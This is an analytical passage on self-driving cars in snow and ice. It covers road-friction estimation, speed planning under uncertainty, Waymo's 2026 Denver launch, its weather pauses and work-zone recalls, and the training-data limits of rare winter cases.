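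Langstrand and Rabi propose measuring grip on sharp bends, where tyres have to work harder. As a car enters the bend, a roadside unit sends it a map of the road and a recommended speed. In the bend, the car's software estimates how far the car is sliding sideways and how much its turning rate differs from what its steering should produce. When the car leaves, it sends a short summary, which roadside software converts into a friction coefficient for that car. The unit then takes the median over recent vehicles. This helps because badly worn tyres have about a fifth less grip than new ones, so one car's value may not suit the next.

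The idea was tested in 44,000 simulated runs of one Volvo model round three real Norwegian bends. The typical error for a single car was under 5%. With at least 50 recent vehicles, the worst error of the combined estimate was between 6% and 10%. A 10% error at μ = 0.2 changes the calculated stopping distance from 50 km/h by about 5 m, so a real system this accurate would be very useful.

However, the simulation's road friction values ran from 0.2 to 0.7, so it had no bends as slippery as the icy roads in Finland. The system also excludes straight roads, including straight bridges, which ice over early because cold air reaches both sides of the deck. When Langstrand and Rabi simulated violent manoeuvres that were missing from the training data, the errors became about ten times larger. A car that hits unexpected ice may well be in such a manoeuvre.

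The median is also slow to react. If a bend freezes suddenly and the unit uses the last hour of readings, then in steady traffic the median stays near its old value for about 30 minutes, until more than half the readings come from the ice. A shorter window would react faster but include readings from fewer cars, and the number of cars depends on the share of vehicles equipped to report.

### Choosing a speed from an uncertain estimate

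Suppose a car has 40 m of clear road ahead, and its software puts the chance of snow at μ = 0.35 at 90% and the chance of ice at μ = 0.1 at 10%. Rearranging the stopping formula gives the highest speed from which the car can stop in that distance:

v = √(2μgd).

If the planner assumes ice, the car drives at 32 km/h. It will be able to stop, but on a road where other traffic is doing 60 km/h, a queue will form behind it and some drivers will try to overtake. Gao, Beal and colleagues (2022) note in *Boxes-based Representation and Data Sharing of Road Surface Friction for CAVs* that assuming the worst also wastes road capacity.

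If the planner instead uses the average of the two possibilities, μ = 0.325, the car drives at about 57 km/h. On snow it stops with 3 m to spare. On ice it would need 130 m to stop, and would hit an obstacle 40 m away at 48 km/h. Averaging μ also understates the average stopping distance, because the distance rises increasingly steeply as μ falls. From 50 km/h, μ = 0.325 gives a stopping distance of 30 m, but the weighted average of the distances on snow and ice is 35 m.

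A common compromise is to plan with the estimate minus a margin. With an estimate of 0.35 and a typical error of 0.10, subtracting twice the error leaves 0.15, which allows 39 km/h with 40 m of clear road. Halving the error to 0.05 would let the planner use 0.25 and drive at 50 km/h, which is a practical reason to improve the sensors.

This only works if the software's stated margin of error is accurate. In simulation, FrictionMap's margins were slightly too wide, containing the true value 75% of the time against a target of 68%. Danci and colleagues found that only one of the estimation methods they compared gave a statistically calibrated margin. Maanpää and colleagues' network does not give one, although they say a self-driving car would need it.

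A safety margin also does not protect against a wrong classification. If a camera labels black ice as wet asphalt, the estimated friction coefficient is 0.7 when the real one is 0.1, and no sensible margin covers that difference. Near freezing, a careful planner would have to treat ice as a separate possibility and slow down unless it had evidence against it, such as recent readings from cars that braked there.

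### Grip across a single lane

So far μ has had one value at each point along the road, but it can also vary across a snowy lane. If traffic has worn the wheel tracks down to bare asphalt and left snow between them, a car with all its wheels in the tracks can stop from 50 km/h in about 12 m, while a car with all its wheels on the snow needs 28 m. If traffic has instead polished the tracks to ice with μ = 0.1, the car in the tracks needs 98 m and the car on the snow still needs 28 m. A car's position in the lane can therefore matter as much as its speed.

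The worst position may be with the wheels on one side in snow and those on the other on bare asphalt, like the taxi in the earlier example. In principle, a car in this position could brake with the average grip of the two sides and stop in about 17 m. If its brakes limited both sides to the grip available on snow, to keep the car from swinging, it would need 28 m.

Maanpää and colleagues' grip maps mostly followed the edges of clear tyre tracks on snowy roads, and a car's planner would need that detail to choose between tracks. But the maps blurred sharp changes in grip, and their quality was uncertain in the next lane, where the sensor had rarely taken readings. Roadside cameras like those in Ojala and Alamikkotervo's work give one grip estimate for the whole road, which can be used to warn drivers to slow down but not to choose a car's track.

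Gao and colleagues simulated a detailed friction map shared between cars. They modelled 496 m of a two-lane Pennsylvania highway with an icy, rutted bridge, and had 1,038 simulated cars drive over it in half an hour. Each car continuously estimated friction from the forces in its steering and sent the results to a database, which averaged them in squares of 10 cm. They then merged similar squares into 104 rectangles, which made a 30-kilobyte file, small enough to send to cars. The typical error was about 0.02. That accuracy depends on every car being able to estimate friction without hard braking or cornering, which most real cars can't do.

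The map also had no readings for many squares outside the ruts, because almost no car drove there. The researchers filled each of these squares with the value of the nearest measured square and marked the estimate as highly uncertain. On a real road, this would often give untouched snow the same grip value as the rut next to it. A car that left the ruts to follow its mapped lane would be driving where the shared map is least reliable.

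## The record of deployed services

When a Waymo taxi encounters a slippery patch, it sends the location to the rest of the fleet, according to a company representative named Chen in *Is Waymo ready for winter?*. This is much simpler than the simulated friction map. Waymo has not described the message in more detail, and it may only warn of a location, without giving a value of μ or showing which part of the lane the ice covers.

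The usefulness of these alerts depends on how often a car passes. Prentzel (2026) reports in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* that "dozens" of cars serve 60 square miles (155 km²) of the city. If 50 of them are moving at an average of 15 mph (24 km/h), they cover 750 miles an hour in total. If each square mile has 20 miles of street, the area has 2,400 miles to cover counting both directions, so a car would pass any given spot in each direction about once every three hours on average. Taxis concentrate on busy streets, so the interval would be longer on quiet side streets. Meltwater on a shaded junction can freeze well within that time, and a car that crosses it without braking or turning may not detect the ice.

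Chen also said that Waymo's system can handle black ice, and cited sub-zero temperatures in Austin the previous winter. Cold weather alone does not show that the cars encountered much ice, and Chen did not say how many icy patches the cars detected or missed.

### Waymo's winter method

*Creating an all-weather Driver*, an article Waymo published in October 2025, sets out the company's four-step approach to winter and describes how its software recognises snow and ice. The approach begins by sorting winter into kinds of weather, road surface and roadside snow. A picture in the article separates icy streets, ploughed roads, tyre tracks, light dustings, falling snow and slush, but the article does not explain whether a car that meets tyre tracks keeps to its map or moves over into them. It mentions that the software draws on the behaviour of other road users, and gives blocked roads and detours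 as examples.

Waymo is designing one system for every city instead of a separate winter version, so a car in Denver runs the same software as one in foggy San Francisco. It then validates the system on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. Engineers probably learn the most about grip on the closed courses, because they can make a car lose traction on ice there, which should almost never happen in a taxi with passengers.

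Finally, the company opens or expands a service, with guidelines on when its cars will operate in local conditions. Whether a passenger can get a ride in the snow depends on those guidelines, but the article does not include them. It also gives no pass mark for any of the earlier steps, so readers can tell what kind of testing Waymo does but not how well the cars did.

Waymo's main test sites were Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada in California. In the winter of 2025–26 it also had cars in several snowy cities. Its fleet reached Denver in September 2025, and the company described the newest version of its system as "engineered to autonomously sustain operations in harsher climates", according to The Denver Gazette (2025). Denver then had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century, according to Westword, and the cars drove in little snow there.

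Waymo told the local television station Denver7 that data from snowier cities that season would prepare its entire fleet for harsher conditions (*Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, 2026). That is reasonable for anything that is the same everywhere, such as how slush looks to a camera or how snowflakes scatter a laser beam. But cars would have to learn in Denver where the city's ploughs push the snow and which streets develop a single shared pair of ruts.

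### Public rides in Denver

Waymo began public rides in Denver on 1 September 2026, at first for selected people who had downloaded its app. The cars are Ojais, electric vans that Waymo adapted from a Zeekr model and fitted with its sixth-generation system, which has better sensor cleaning for snow. The service covers most of the city but not the airport.

According to Chuang (2026), in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*, Waymo tested before the launch with an employee in the driver's seat, then with people only in the passenger seats, and then with nobody in the car. By late August the Ojais had been carrying employees for more than a month. Denver7's winter report still described humans in the driver's seats, so most of the testing without a driver probably took place in spring and summer.

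Denver gets about 56 inches (142 cm) of snow a year, compared with less than five in Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. The article adds that Waymo did not say whether its cars would drive in snow. The Colorado Sun had reported in an earlier fact-check that the company was preparing to carry passengers during Denver's winter months. Winter service would not necessarily mean driving in snow, since the cars could stay in the depot whenever there is snow on the streets.

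The clearest written limit is in Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed in California in August, which includes all rain and fog but rules out driverless operation when there is "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway". Under that wording, a car could carry passengers through falling snow that melts on the road, the conditions in which the Minnesota camera kept its excellent rating, but not on a street where traffic has worn ruts through lying snow. The document gives no depth or share of the road that would count as widespread, so a road with bare wheel tracks and snow over the paint, for example, might be judged either way.

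The limit covers both of Waymo's vehicle types, including the Ojai. It is weak evidence about Denver because it belongs to a California permit, and its wording has not changed since an application that the state approved in March 2025. Waymo may have set different limits for Colorado. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an account of a Waymo car carrying public passengers over snow-covered streets in Denver. Waymo runs a driverless service in the city, but it is not yet clear whether that service will operate in this winter's snowstorms.

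Other cold cities are at earlier stages. Waymo has announced a service for Detroit. In November 2025 it began driving in Minneapolis with a mix of older and newer vehicles, which it expected to run without drivers eventually (Waymo, 2025). It planned to start mapping Munich in autumn 2026 for a service in late 2027. Waymo may be more open about its weather limits in Munich, because EU rules make them part of the vehicle's type approval. A regulator would then have to examine how Waymo defines too much snow, which Waymo seems largely to decide for itself in Denver.

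### Weather pauses

Waymo stopped some or all of its service several times in 2026. News reports often ran the episodes together, but they had different causes.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars entered freeway work zones in Phoenix | Missed ramp closure signs | Temporary freeway limits |
| 20 April | An empty car drove into a flooded stretch of road | Slowed for the water but did not stop | Recall and weather limits |
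| 18 May | Seven cars entered freeway work zones in the San Francisco Bay Area | Drove between cones | Freeway pause, then recall |
| About 20 May | Cars met floodwater in Atlanta | Heavy rain | Pause in six southern cities |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a closed part of US Route 101 | Work zone | California freeway order |
| 6 November | A car tried to pass police slowing traffic on Interstate 280 | Police traffic break | Contributed to the same order |
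| 23 November | None | Storm forecast | All Bay Area rides paused |

None of these pauses was for snow, but the one for flooding is the most relevant to it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) contains Waymo's account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. On a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. So the sensors had detected the hazard, but the planner chose the wrong response. Software that correctly identifies a street as icy could fail in the same way, by slowing down a little where it should not drive at all.

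As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely. A month later, its cars still met floodwater in Atlanta. One had to be recovered and a handful of others were held up, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Such limits depend on predicting where the hazard will be, and a downpour or snow squall can arrive before an operator updates the map.

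Waymo then stopped service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. Its statement, quoted in Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, described such pauses as "proactive decisions". Waymo and San Francisco's mayor announced a pause in Bay Area rides from 23 November, ahead of storms forecast for Thanksgiving week, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

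Waymo would probably make similar decisions in snow. Chen said the company may pause service when roads are unsafe and most people are staying at home, and that the threshold would vary by city because a light snowfall can shut down one city and barely slow another. Following human drivers in this way makes sense for demand, but it is a rough guide to what the software can handle. People in Denver go to work in conditions that would close Atlanta, and the cars would have to drive in those conditions too.

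Pausing service early also keeps many cars from reaching their limits and stopping in the road at the same time. A power cut in San Francisco in 2025 stopped Waymo cars in the middle of streets, as Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) recalls, and at least a hundred of the Chinese company Baidu's taxis once stopped abruptly in traffic. TNW reports that Waymo compares a safe stop in bad weather to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass. One car doing this is harmless, but dozens doing it within the same half hour, on streets that ploughs need to clear, would be a nuisance at best. It would be better to send the fleet home when the forecast turns bad, even though this would mean cancelling rides on some days when the snow never comes.

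### Construction zones

Even in clear weather, a work zone poses the same problem as a snowy road, because the paint and the stored map show one lane while traffic follows another, marked by cones. The Minnesota van's camera made a small error of this kind when it reported the original lane and missed a taped diversion. Waymo's cars have far more sensors, detailed maps and a great deal of driving experience, yet Waymo withdrew them from freeways twice in 2026 because of work zones.

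In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned work zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how its operation learned of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off the next lane and into an area where crews were working.

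Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the work zone, or may have given too much weight to avoiding some other freeway hazard. In the second case, better cone detection would not fix the problem, because a car can detect every cone correctly and still cross the line of cones if its planner rates a truck merging from the other side as the greater danger. The same conflict could arise on a snowy road, where moving out of the ruts to make room for a merging truck puts the wheels on untested snow.

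Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told a television station that the car sped up to about 70 mph (113 km/h) in the closed lane and that nobody answered when he called for help (The Washington Times, 2026). The speed is his estimate, though Waymo also wrote in its defect description that the cars drove "at speed" in work zones.

Waymo stopped all freeway rides and later recalled 3,871 cars with its fifth-generation system. New software was meant to recognise freeway work zones more reliably, rank them above other hazards and slow the car if it might be in one. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, but *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) still described the Bay Area return as days away on 30 July.

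It happened again about three months later, on 5 November, when three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The traffic break did not involve lane markings, so it belongs in a separate category, but as in the work zones, a temporary instruction overrode the normal rules of the road.

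California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, restricted Waymo's freeway driving from 11 November. Its spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". He said these incidents came after restrictions and corrections prompted by an earlier incident in May. The order stays in force until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action, and the DMV has given no timetable.

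Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume. It also restricted its freeway operations in other markets in order to "evaluate our performance", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The withdrawal did not change the service in Denver, which had no freeway rides. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

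These incidents were rare as a share of all work zone passes. Waymo told Fox Business that its cars pass through work zones more than 10,000 times a day. That would be at least 380,000 passes over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, with 13 known entries into closed areas, or about one per 29,000 passes. But the 10,000 presumably includes work zones on ordinary city streets, where most of the driving takes place, and all 13 entries were on freeways. Waymo had also restricted freeway driving for part of that period. The rate per freeway work zone must have been a good deal higher, but Waymo has not published how often its cars pass through one.

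The clustering of the errors may matter more than their rate. Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days, and the three in November happened on one. Human drivers mostly make different mistakes from one another, but cars that run the same software will tend to make the same mistake at the same place until somebody changes the software or the map. For example, every taxi that passes a snowbank one morning could mistake it for a lane edge.

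Work zones are also easier than snow in some ways. Cones and signs have a fixed legal meaning, crews usually plan closures in advance, and the road has normal grip. The lanes that drivers improvise in snow have no signs, move during the day, and may not match the legal lanes. However, snow usually slows traffic, and the worst of these failures took place at freeway speed, so Waymo's trouble with cones does not prove that its cars would misjudge ruts on a 25 mph street. The failures show that good localisation and large amounts of driving have not been enough for the cars to settle which lane is current when the evidence conflicts.

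### Tesla and the shuttles

Tesla's record is much harder to interpret because the company sells driver assistance to private owners, and a snowy trip without a crash may reflect the driver's skill. Most of the public evidence is video from owners, such as the early Autosteer clip from a snowy road. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's camera-only driving software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Like snow, these conditions make it harder for cameras to see the road, but none of the four crashes happened in snow.

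The goMARTI project in Grand Rapids, in northern Minnesota, has offered rides in automated minivans since 2022, before Waymo came to the state. An operator on board can take the wheel. The project is a useful test of whether people in a cold rural town will use such a service. How much it shows about the software's performance in snow depends on how many winter miles the operator drove by hand, and passenger totals don't separate those miles from the rest.

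### Crash figures from a fleet that can stay at home

A driverless taxi company can suspend service when it snows, while most people who have to get to work must still travel. Suppose three days in every hundred are snowy and the risk of a crash on those days is five times the normal risk. If a normal day counts as 1 unit of risk, a driver who goes out every day accumulates 97 + 3 × 5 = 112 units over the hundred days, or 1.12 a day. A fleet that drives exactly as well but stays in the depot on snowy days averages 1.00 per day of driving, about 11% lower. The fleet would look safer without driving any better, and its record would contain no information about how it drives in snow.

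According to Potter, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles. That gap is too large to be explained by avoiding bad days. But almost all of those miles come from cities that rarely get snow, so the figure cannot be applied to a Denver street in January. A figure for snow would also need a human crash rate from snowy roads, or the cars could look bad only because snow raises everyone's crash rate.

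Waymo has driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, too few to determine on their own whether its cars are as safe there as human drivers, and it has not said how many of those miles were driven without a person at the wheel. If a fleet drives 50,000 miles without a crash, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on its true crash rate, at 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of miles, or about one crash per 17,000 miles. If human drivers in the same conditions crashed once per 500,000 miles, Waymo would need 1.5 million crash-free miles in snow to show that it was at least as good. Comparing minor events such as skids or lane departures would take fewer miles because they happen more often, but operators seldom publish those events or break down their mileage by road surface.

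Videos supply some of the missing evidence, but they are easy to misjudge. Waymo's article on winter includes clips of its cars in a snow chamber, in simulation and on real roads. A clip can prove that a car managed a street once, but not how many attempts there were, and it often doesn't show whether anyone was ready to take over. Passengers' videos have the opposite bias, toward failures; the freeway clips spread because something had gone wrong. If Denver's cars do drive in snow this winter, the first footage will probably include both kinds, but the number of hours the service was closed will be a better measure of its ability.

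## Why rare winter cases resist training data

Waymo has driven too few miles in snow to show how safely its cars drive there, and its software has to learn from those same miles. More data may not solve the problem, for three reasons. Winter cases are rare, their conditions combine in too many ways for anyone to collect them all, and the correct path can change from day to day where drivers make improvised lanes. More examples help a great deal with rarity, somewhat with combinations, and much less with changing paths.

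### How rare the cases are

In *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, an October 2025 interview with The Verge, Robert Chen, Waymo's product lead for weather, said that snow often makes up less than 5% of the company's driving data, and rarer conditions a fraction of a percent. Snow's share may be well below 5%, since tens of thousands of snowy miles out of more than 100 million come to less than 0.1%, though Chen may have been counting test drives as well.

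*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes 8,192 hours of driving data from the chip maker NVIDIA, covering more than 10 countries. Snow or ice covered the road in 5% of the data, about 410 hours, and 4% of the data came from rural roads. If snow and ice were as common on rural roads as in the data overall, the collection would contain about 16 hours of snowy or icy rural roads.

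Nobody appears to have published how often traffic in snow leaves the marked lanes, so these numbers are invented. Suppose 1% of a fleet's miles are snowy, and on 1% of those the traffic has settled into improvised lanes. A million miles of driving would then include 100 miles in improvised lanes, or four hours at 25 mph (40 km/h). Those 100 miles wouldn't provide 100 different examples, because a car that follows the same ruts for 10 miles keeps recording the same improvised lane.

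Proving that the software works takes even more miles. The rule of three, which limits what Waymo's crash-free miles in snow can prove, applies here too. It takes 3/r failure-free miles to show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than r times per mile, because a car that fails at rate r has only about a 5% chance (e^(−3)) of driving that far without a failure. To show that a car misjudges improvised lanes less than once in 10,000 miles of them, a company needs 30,000 such miles without a failure. If 100 of every million miles driven have improvised lanes, that takes 300 million miles of ordinary driving, and a single failure raises the total to about 470 million. Waymo had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles by February 2026.

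Rarity also weakens training. A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers in the direction that reduces its errors on a batch of examples. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider batches in which only a small share of the examples, ρ, contains anything useful about the rare event. The others add noise to the estimated direction. If the noise is about the same for all examples, the estimate's variance is at least 1/ρ times what it would be using only the useful ones. In the invented fleet ρ is 0.0001, so the network would need about 10,000 times as many examples to estimate the direction equally precisely.

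Liu and Feng's first remedy is to train on the rare examples alone, which companies can collect deliberately. If sixteen test cars each drove eight hours a day for 100 snowy days, they would record 12,800 hours of snow, about 30 times as much as NVIDIA's collection holds. Software error tends to fall as a power of the amount of data. If it were inversely proportional to the fifth root, another invented number, 30 times the data would roughly halve it. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 paper, also cites an earlier study in which adding rare scenarios improved driving software more than adding randomly chosen ones.

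So for snow in general, rarity is mostly a question of cost. Improvised lanes are harder to collect enough data on. If they made up 1% of snowy driving, the sixteen cars would record about 3,200 miles of them in a winter, and would need more than nine winters to reach the 30,000 miles in the safety example.

Someone also has to find the rare cases in the recordings. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs with fixed rules and AI models. The search picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, which left 0.03% of the total. The rules sort scenes into 11 categories, including one for construction but none for snow or ice.

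Software could probably find improvised lanes by flagging any stretch where several vehicles in a row drove more than half a metre from the middle of the mapped lane. Xu and colleagues' logs already include maps and the tracked paths of other vehicles, so the search would need no new sensors.

### How conditions combine

A snowy street can vary in the depth of the snow, the surface inside the tracks, the light, the type of road and the amount of traffic. If each factor has four levels, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The invented fleet's 100 useful miles, spread evenly, would give each combination about 160 m of road. A sixth factor with four levels would cut that to about 40 m.

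Liu and Feng give the general version. If all we know about a function of d variables is that its rate of change is limited, approximating it to within an error of ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^d examples. With ε = 1/4 and d = 5, that is again 1,024.

This argument assumes that the software must see every combination, which is often untrue. If each factor had its own separate effect, the software would need to learn only one baseline plus three differences for each factor, or 16 numbers in all. Neural networks are good at exploiting this kind of structure. Liu and Feng point out that neural networks play Go at a superhuman level, although the game has about 10³⁶⁰ possible states. Test designers use the same idea, since 16 well-chosen scenes can include every pair of levels and 64 can include every set of three.

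Training on each factor separately fails when the factors interact. Where both directions of traffic share one pair of ruts, a car should stay in the ruts until another car approaches from the other direction. Examples of shared ruts without oncoming traffic teach the software to hold its course, and so do examples of oncoming traffic on a bare two-lane road. The software learns to move over only from examples with both shared ruts and oncoming traffic. Engineers can collect or simulate those examples once they think of the combination, but they may not know which other interactions matter until a car handles one badly.

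Deep learning can handle many variables when it has plenty of examples, but the cases in which those variables interact have the fewest.

### When the correct path moves

The argument from moving paths depends on the difference between two kinds of distribution shift. Let x be the software's inputs, such as camera images, lidar scans and the stored map, and let y be the correct output, here the path the car should take. Covariate shift changes P(x), how often each input occurs, but not P(y|x), which outputs are correct for a given input. Concept shift changes P(y|x), so the same input now has a different correct output.

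If snow whitens a street overnight, but the plough clears its full width and everyone drives in the marked lanes, the images look new while the correct path stays the same. This is covariate shift. Training on more winter images fixes it, because the correct path recorded for each image remains valid. *SnowyLane* provides simulated winter images for such training. Phil Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Verge that people recognise a stop sign when they can see only a third of it, but software may not if it has never trained on partly covered signs. Training on pictures of signs with snow on them should fix that.

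After the next storm, the plough leaves a bank along one side of the same street, and traffic settles a metre to the left. Wind then fills in the tracks, so the empty road looks much as it did after the first storm, but the correct path has moved by a metre. This is an example of concept shift.

According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), a machine learning paper unrelated to driving, concept shift can occur where classes are defined relative to some frame of reference. An improvised lane, unlike a painted one, exists only relative to where other people are driving.

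More images do not solve this. Suppose half the training images of the street come from each storm, and nothing in them shows which storm they followed. A network that minimises its squared error will learn the average, half a metre to the left, and will be wrong by half a metre after both storms. Training it on a million images instead of a hundred only brings its answer closer to that average. A network that gives several possible paths with probabilities avoids this averaging, but it can only rate the two paths as equally likely.

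The correct path for similar images can also differ between cities. If a network trained where ploughs clear the full width of the road, the marked lane will be the correct path in nearly all its images. In a city where ploughs start along the centre line, the same network would predict the wrong path with high confidence. This kind of change is called concept shift. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of educational software, explains that it is perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to because supervised learning estimates P(y|x), the probability of an output given an input, which is what has changed.

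Engineers cannot always tell covariate shift from concept shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is undefined for inputs outside the range of the training data, because there is no earlier answer to compare with. It proposes a measure that remains defined. If a car trained only in Phoenix fails on its first snowy street, engineers can't tell from the failure alone whether the network misread a white road or followed a lane that nobody was using.

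### Cars that change the road they learn from

A car that follows a track deepens it or helps polish it to ice, and a car that drives beside the track starts to widen or replace it. *Performative Prediction* (2020) named the general problem, calling a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts, as when traffic forecasts influence where people drive. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) adds that using a model can cause concept shift.

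The usual response is to retrain on newer data. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the retrained model changes the world again and soon needs retraining.

Snowy roads also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the software. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two causes in one formula:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)·D(θ) + α_t·P_t.

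Here θ is the model, and D_t(θ) is the data that the world produces at time t while the model is in use. D(θ) is the part that responds to the model, P_t is the part that changes by itself, and α_t, between 0 and 1, is the weight of P_t. On a snowy street, ploughs, snowfall and human drivers belong to P_t.

Their analysis becomes simple if θ is just a fleet's sideways position on the road and the loss is squared error. Let ε be how far the responsive part of the traffic moves when the fleet moves by one metre. For any given conditions, the fleet has a stable position, where retraining on the resulting traffic would not move it. Each retraining multiplies the fleet's distance from that position by (1 − α)·ε.

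If a few taxis have a tenth of the influence on the track, and ε = 1, the factor is 0.1, so each retraining removes 90% of the error. Feedback is a small problem for a small fleet. But if ploughs and human drivers move the track half a metre between retrainings, the software is off by about half a metre every time. Lee and Zrnic conclude that retraining on recent data works when the shift is mild and fails when it is unpredictable. A track can move within an afternoon, whereas Waymo took more than a month to begin returning to freeways after its work-zone failures in May 2026.

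Feedback matters more if the fleet makes up most of the traffic. With α near 0 and ε = 1, the factor is close to 1, so retraining barely changes the fleet's path, and the data it collects will support almost any path it adopts. Cars that started by straddling the centre line would press tracks there, record those tracks and learn from them. Lee and Zrnic note that a stable model is not necessarily the best one, and in this case the fleet's data would contain little evidence of the mistake.

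### Generated scenes

When real examples are scarce, engineers can make artificial ones. In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a generative network that produces the scenes a car would encounter as it drives. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos, so it can produce scenes that no Waymo car has recorded. It generates matching camera and lidar data. The published examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and snow on a tropical street lined with palm trees.

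Engineers can control the scenes by describing the weather in words, changing where the simulated car drives, or rearranging the road layout and the other road users. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would record, and one of the examples comes from Norway. Waymo gives no figures for how much any of this improves its driving.

Researchers have published such figures for narrower tasks. *M4World* (2026) describes a generator of artificial driving clips, tested on trucks hauling large trees whose branches almost completely hide the truck from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving contained fewer than five clips of these trucks. The researchers adapted the generator to a few rare clips, produced 500 artificial ones, each 10 seconds long, and added them to 50,000 real clips.

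*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), from NVIDIA, generated new weather and lighting for real driving scenes and used the results to train lane detection software. Its real training set had 2,000 clips.

| Study | Test | Real data only | With generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M4World* | Tree-hauling trucks found | 1.0% | 69.7% |
| *M4World* | Ordinary objects (average precision) | 66.7% | 66.8% |
| *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* | Lane F1 in rain | 0.458 | 0.506 |
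| *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* | Lane F1 in fog | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* | Lane F1 at night | 0.547 | 0.581 |

The truck result is the best evidence that generated data can make up for a shortage of real examples. About 83 minutes of artificial video raised the share of trucks detected from almost none to more than two-thirds, with no loss elsewhere. But the test set has only 99 labelled trucks. If real clips are that scarce, they probably show only a few different vehicles, perhaps including the ones used to adapt the generator.

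The lane gains are smaller, and simple image filters that imitate rain, fog and darkness gave about half of the improvement in rain and fog. The benefit also shrinks as real data is added. With 20,000 real clips, the gain in fog fell from 9.4% to 2.4%. The benefit may therefore be larger in snow, where real data is scarce, but the published results do not score snow separately.

Some reported gains from artificial data may come from longer training. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) found that earlier methods usually trained on artificial data first and then on real data, which doubled the training time. When the researchers doubled the training time on real data alone, the advantage of the artificial data became negligible. Their own method still improved detection with less than 2% artificial samples. Longer training is unlikely to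 explain the truck result, since 500 extra clips add little training time. It is a more plausible explanation for the lane results, because *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* adds its generated clips to the real ones in every pass through the data.

Improvised lanes are harder to generate training data for than trucks covered in branches. The branches don't change what the object is, so the "truck" label on a generated clip is correct. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* generates its scenes from the stored map, and its instructions change the weather but not the layout, so every snowy clip shows the lane where the map has it. Training on many such clips makes a network better at finding the marked lane under snow, but it also teaches the network that snow never changes where the lane is.

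The Waymo World Model could avoid this, because engineers can make the other road users drive a metre to the left. But they would need data from real roads to decide when traffic does that, and by how much. Converted dashcam videos look more promising, since they show the tracks that real drivers made.

*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a review, warns more generally that generated scenes can be physically or behaviourally implausible, so better scores on them may not reduce risk on real roads. The field also has no standard way to measure how fully a generated set covers the range of rare cases.

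### More cities and larger models

A fleet that operates in many cities pools its examples, which helps its cars recognize snow, slush and ice everywhere. Pooling can also help a little when snow shifts the path that traffic follows. A network trained in one city may learn that the marked lane is always correct, while one trained in several cities with different ploughing habits is more likely to learn that in snow the tracks and the traffic predict the path better than the map does. It can learn this only if its inputs include the tracks and the traffic.

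To check whether learning carries over, researchers have to test the software in places it has not seen. Naumann and colleagues took their training, validation and test data from separate geographical regions, and Xu and colleagues included some cities only in the test set. Both tests are stricter than those in the winter studies that put neighbouring video frames in both the training and test sets, but neither paper separately tests whether snow driving carries over.

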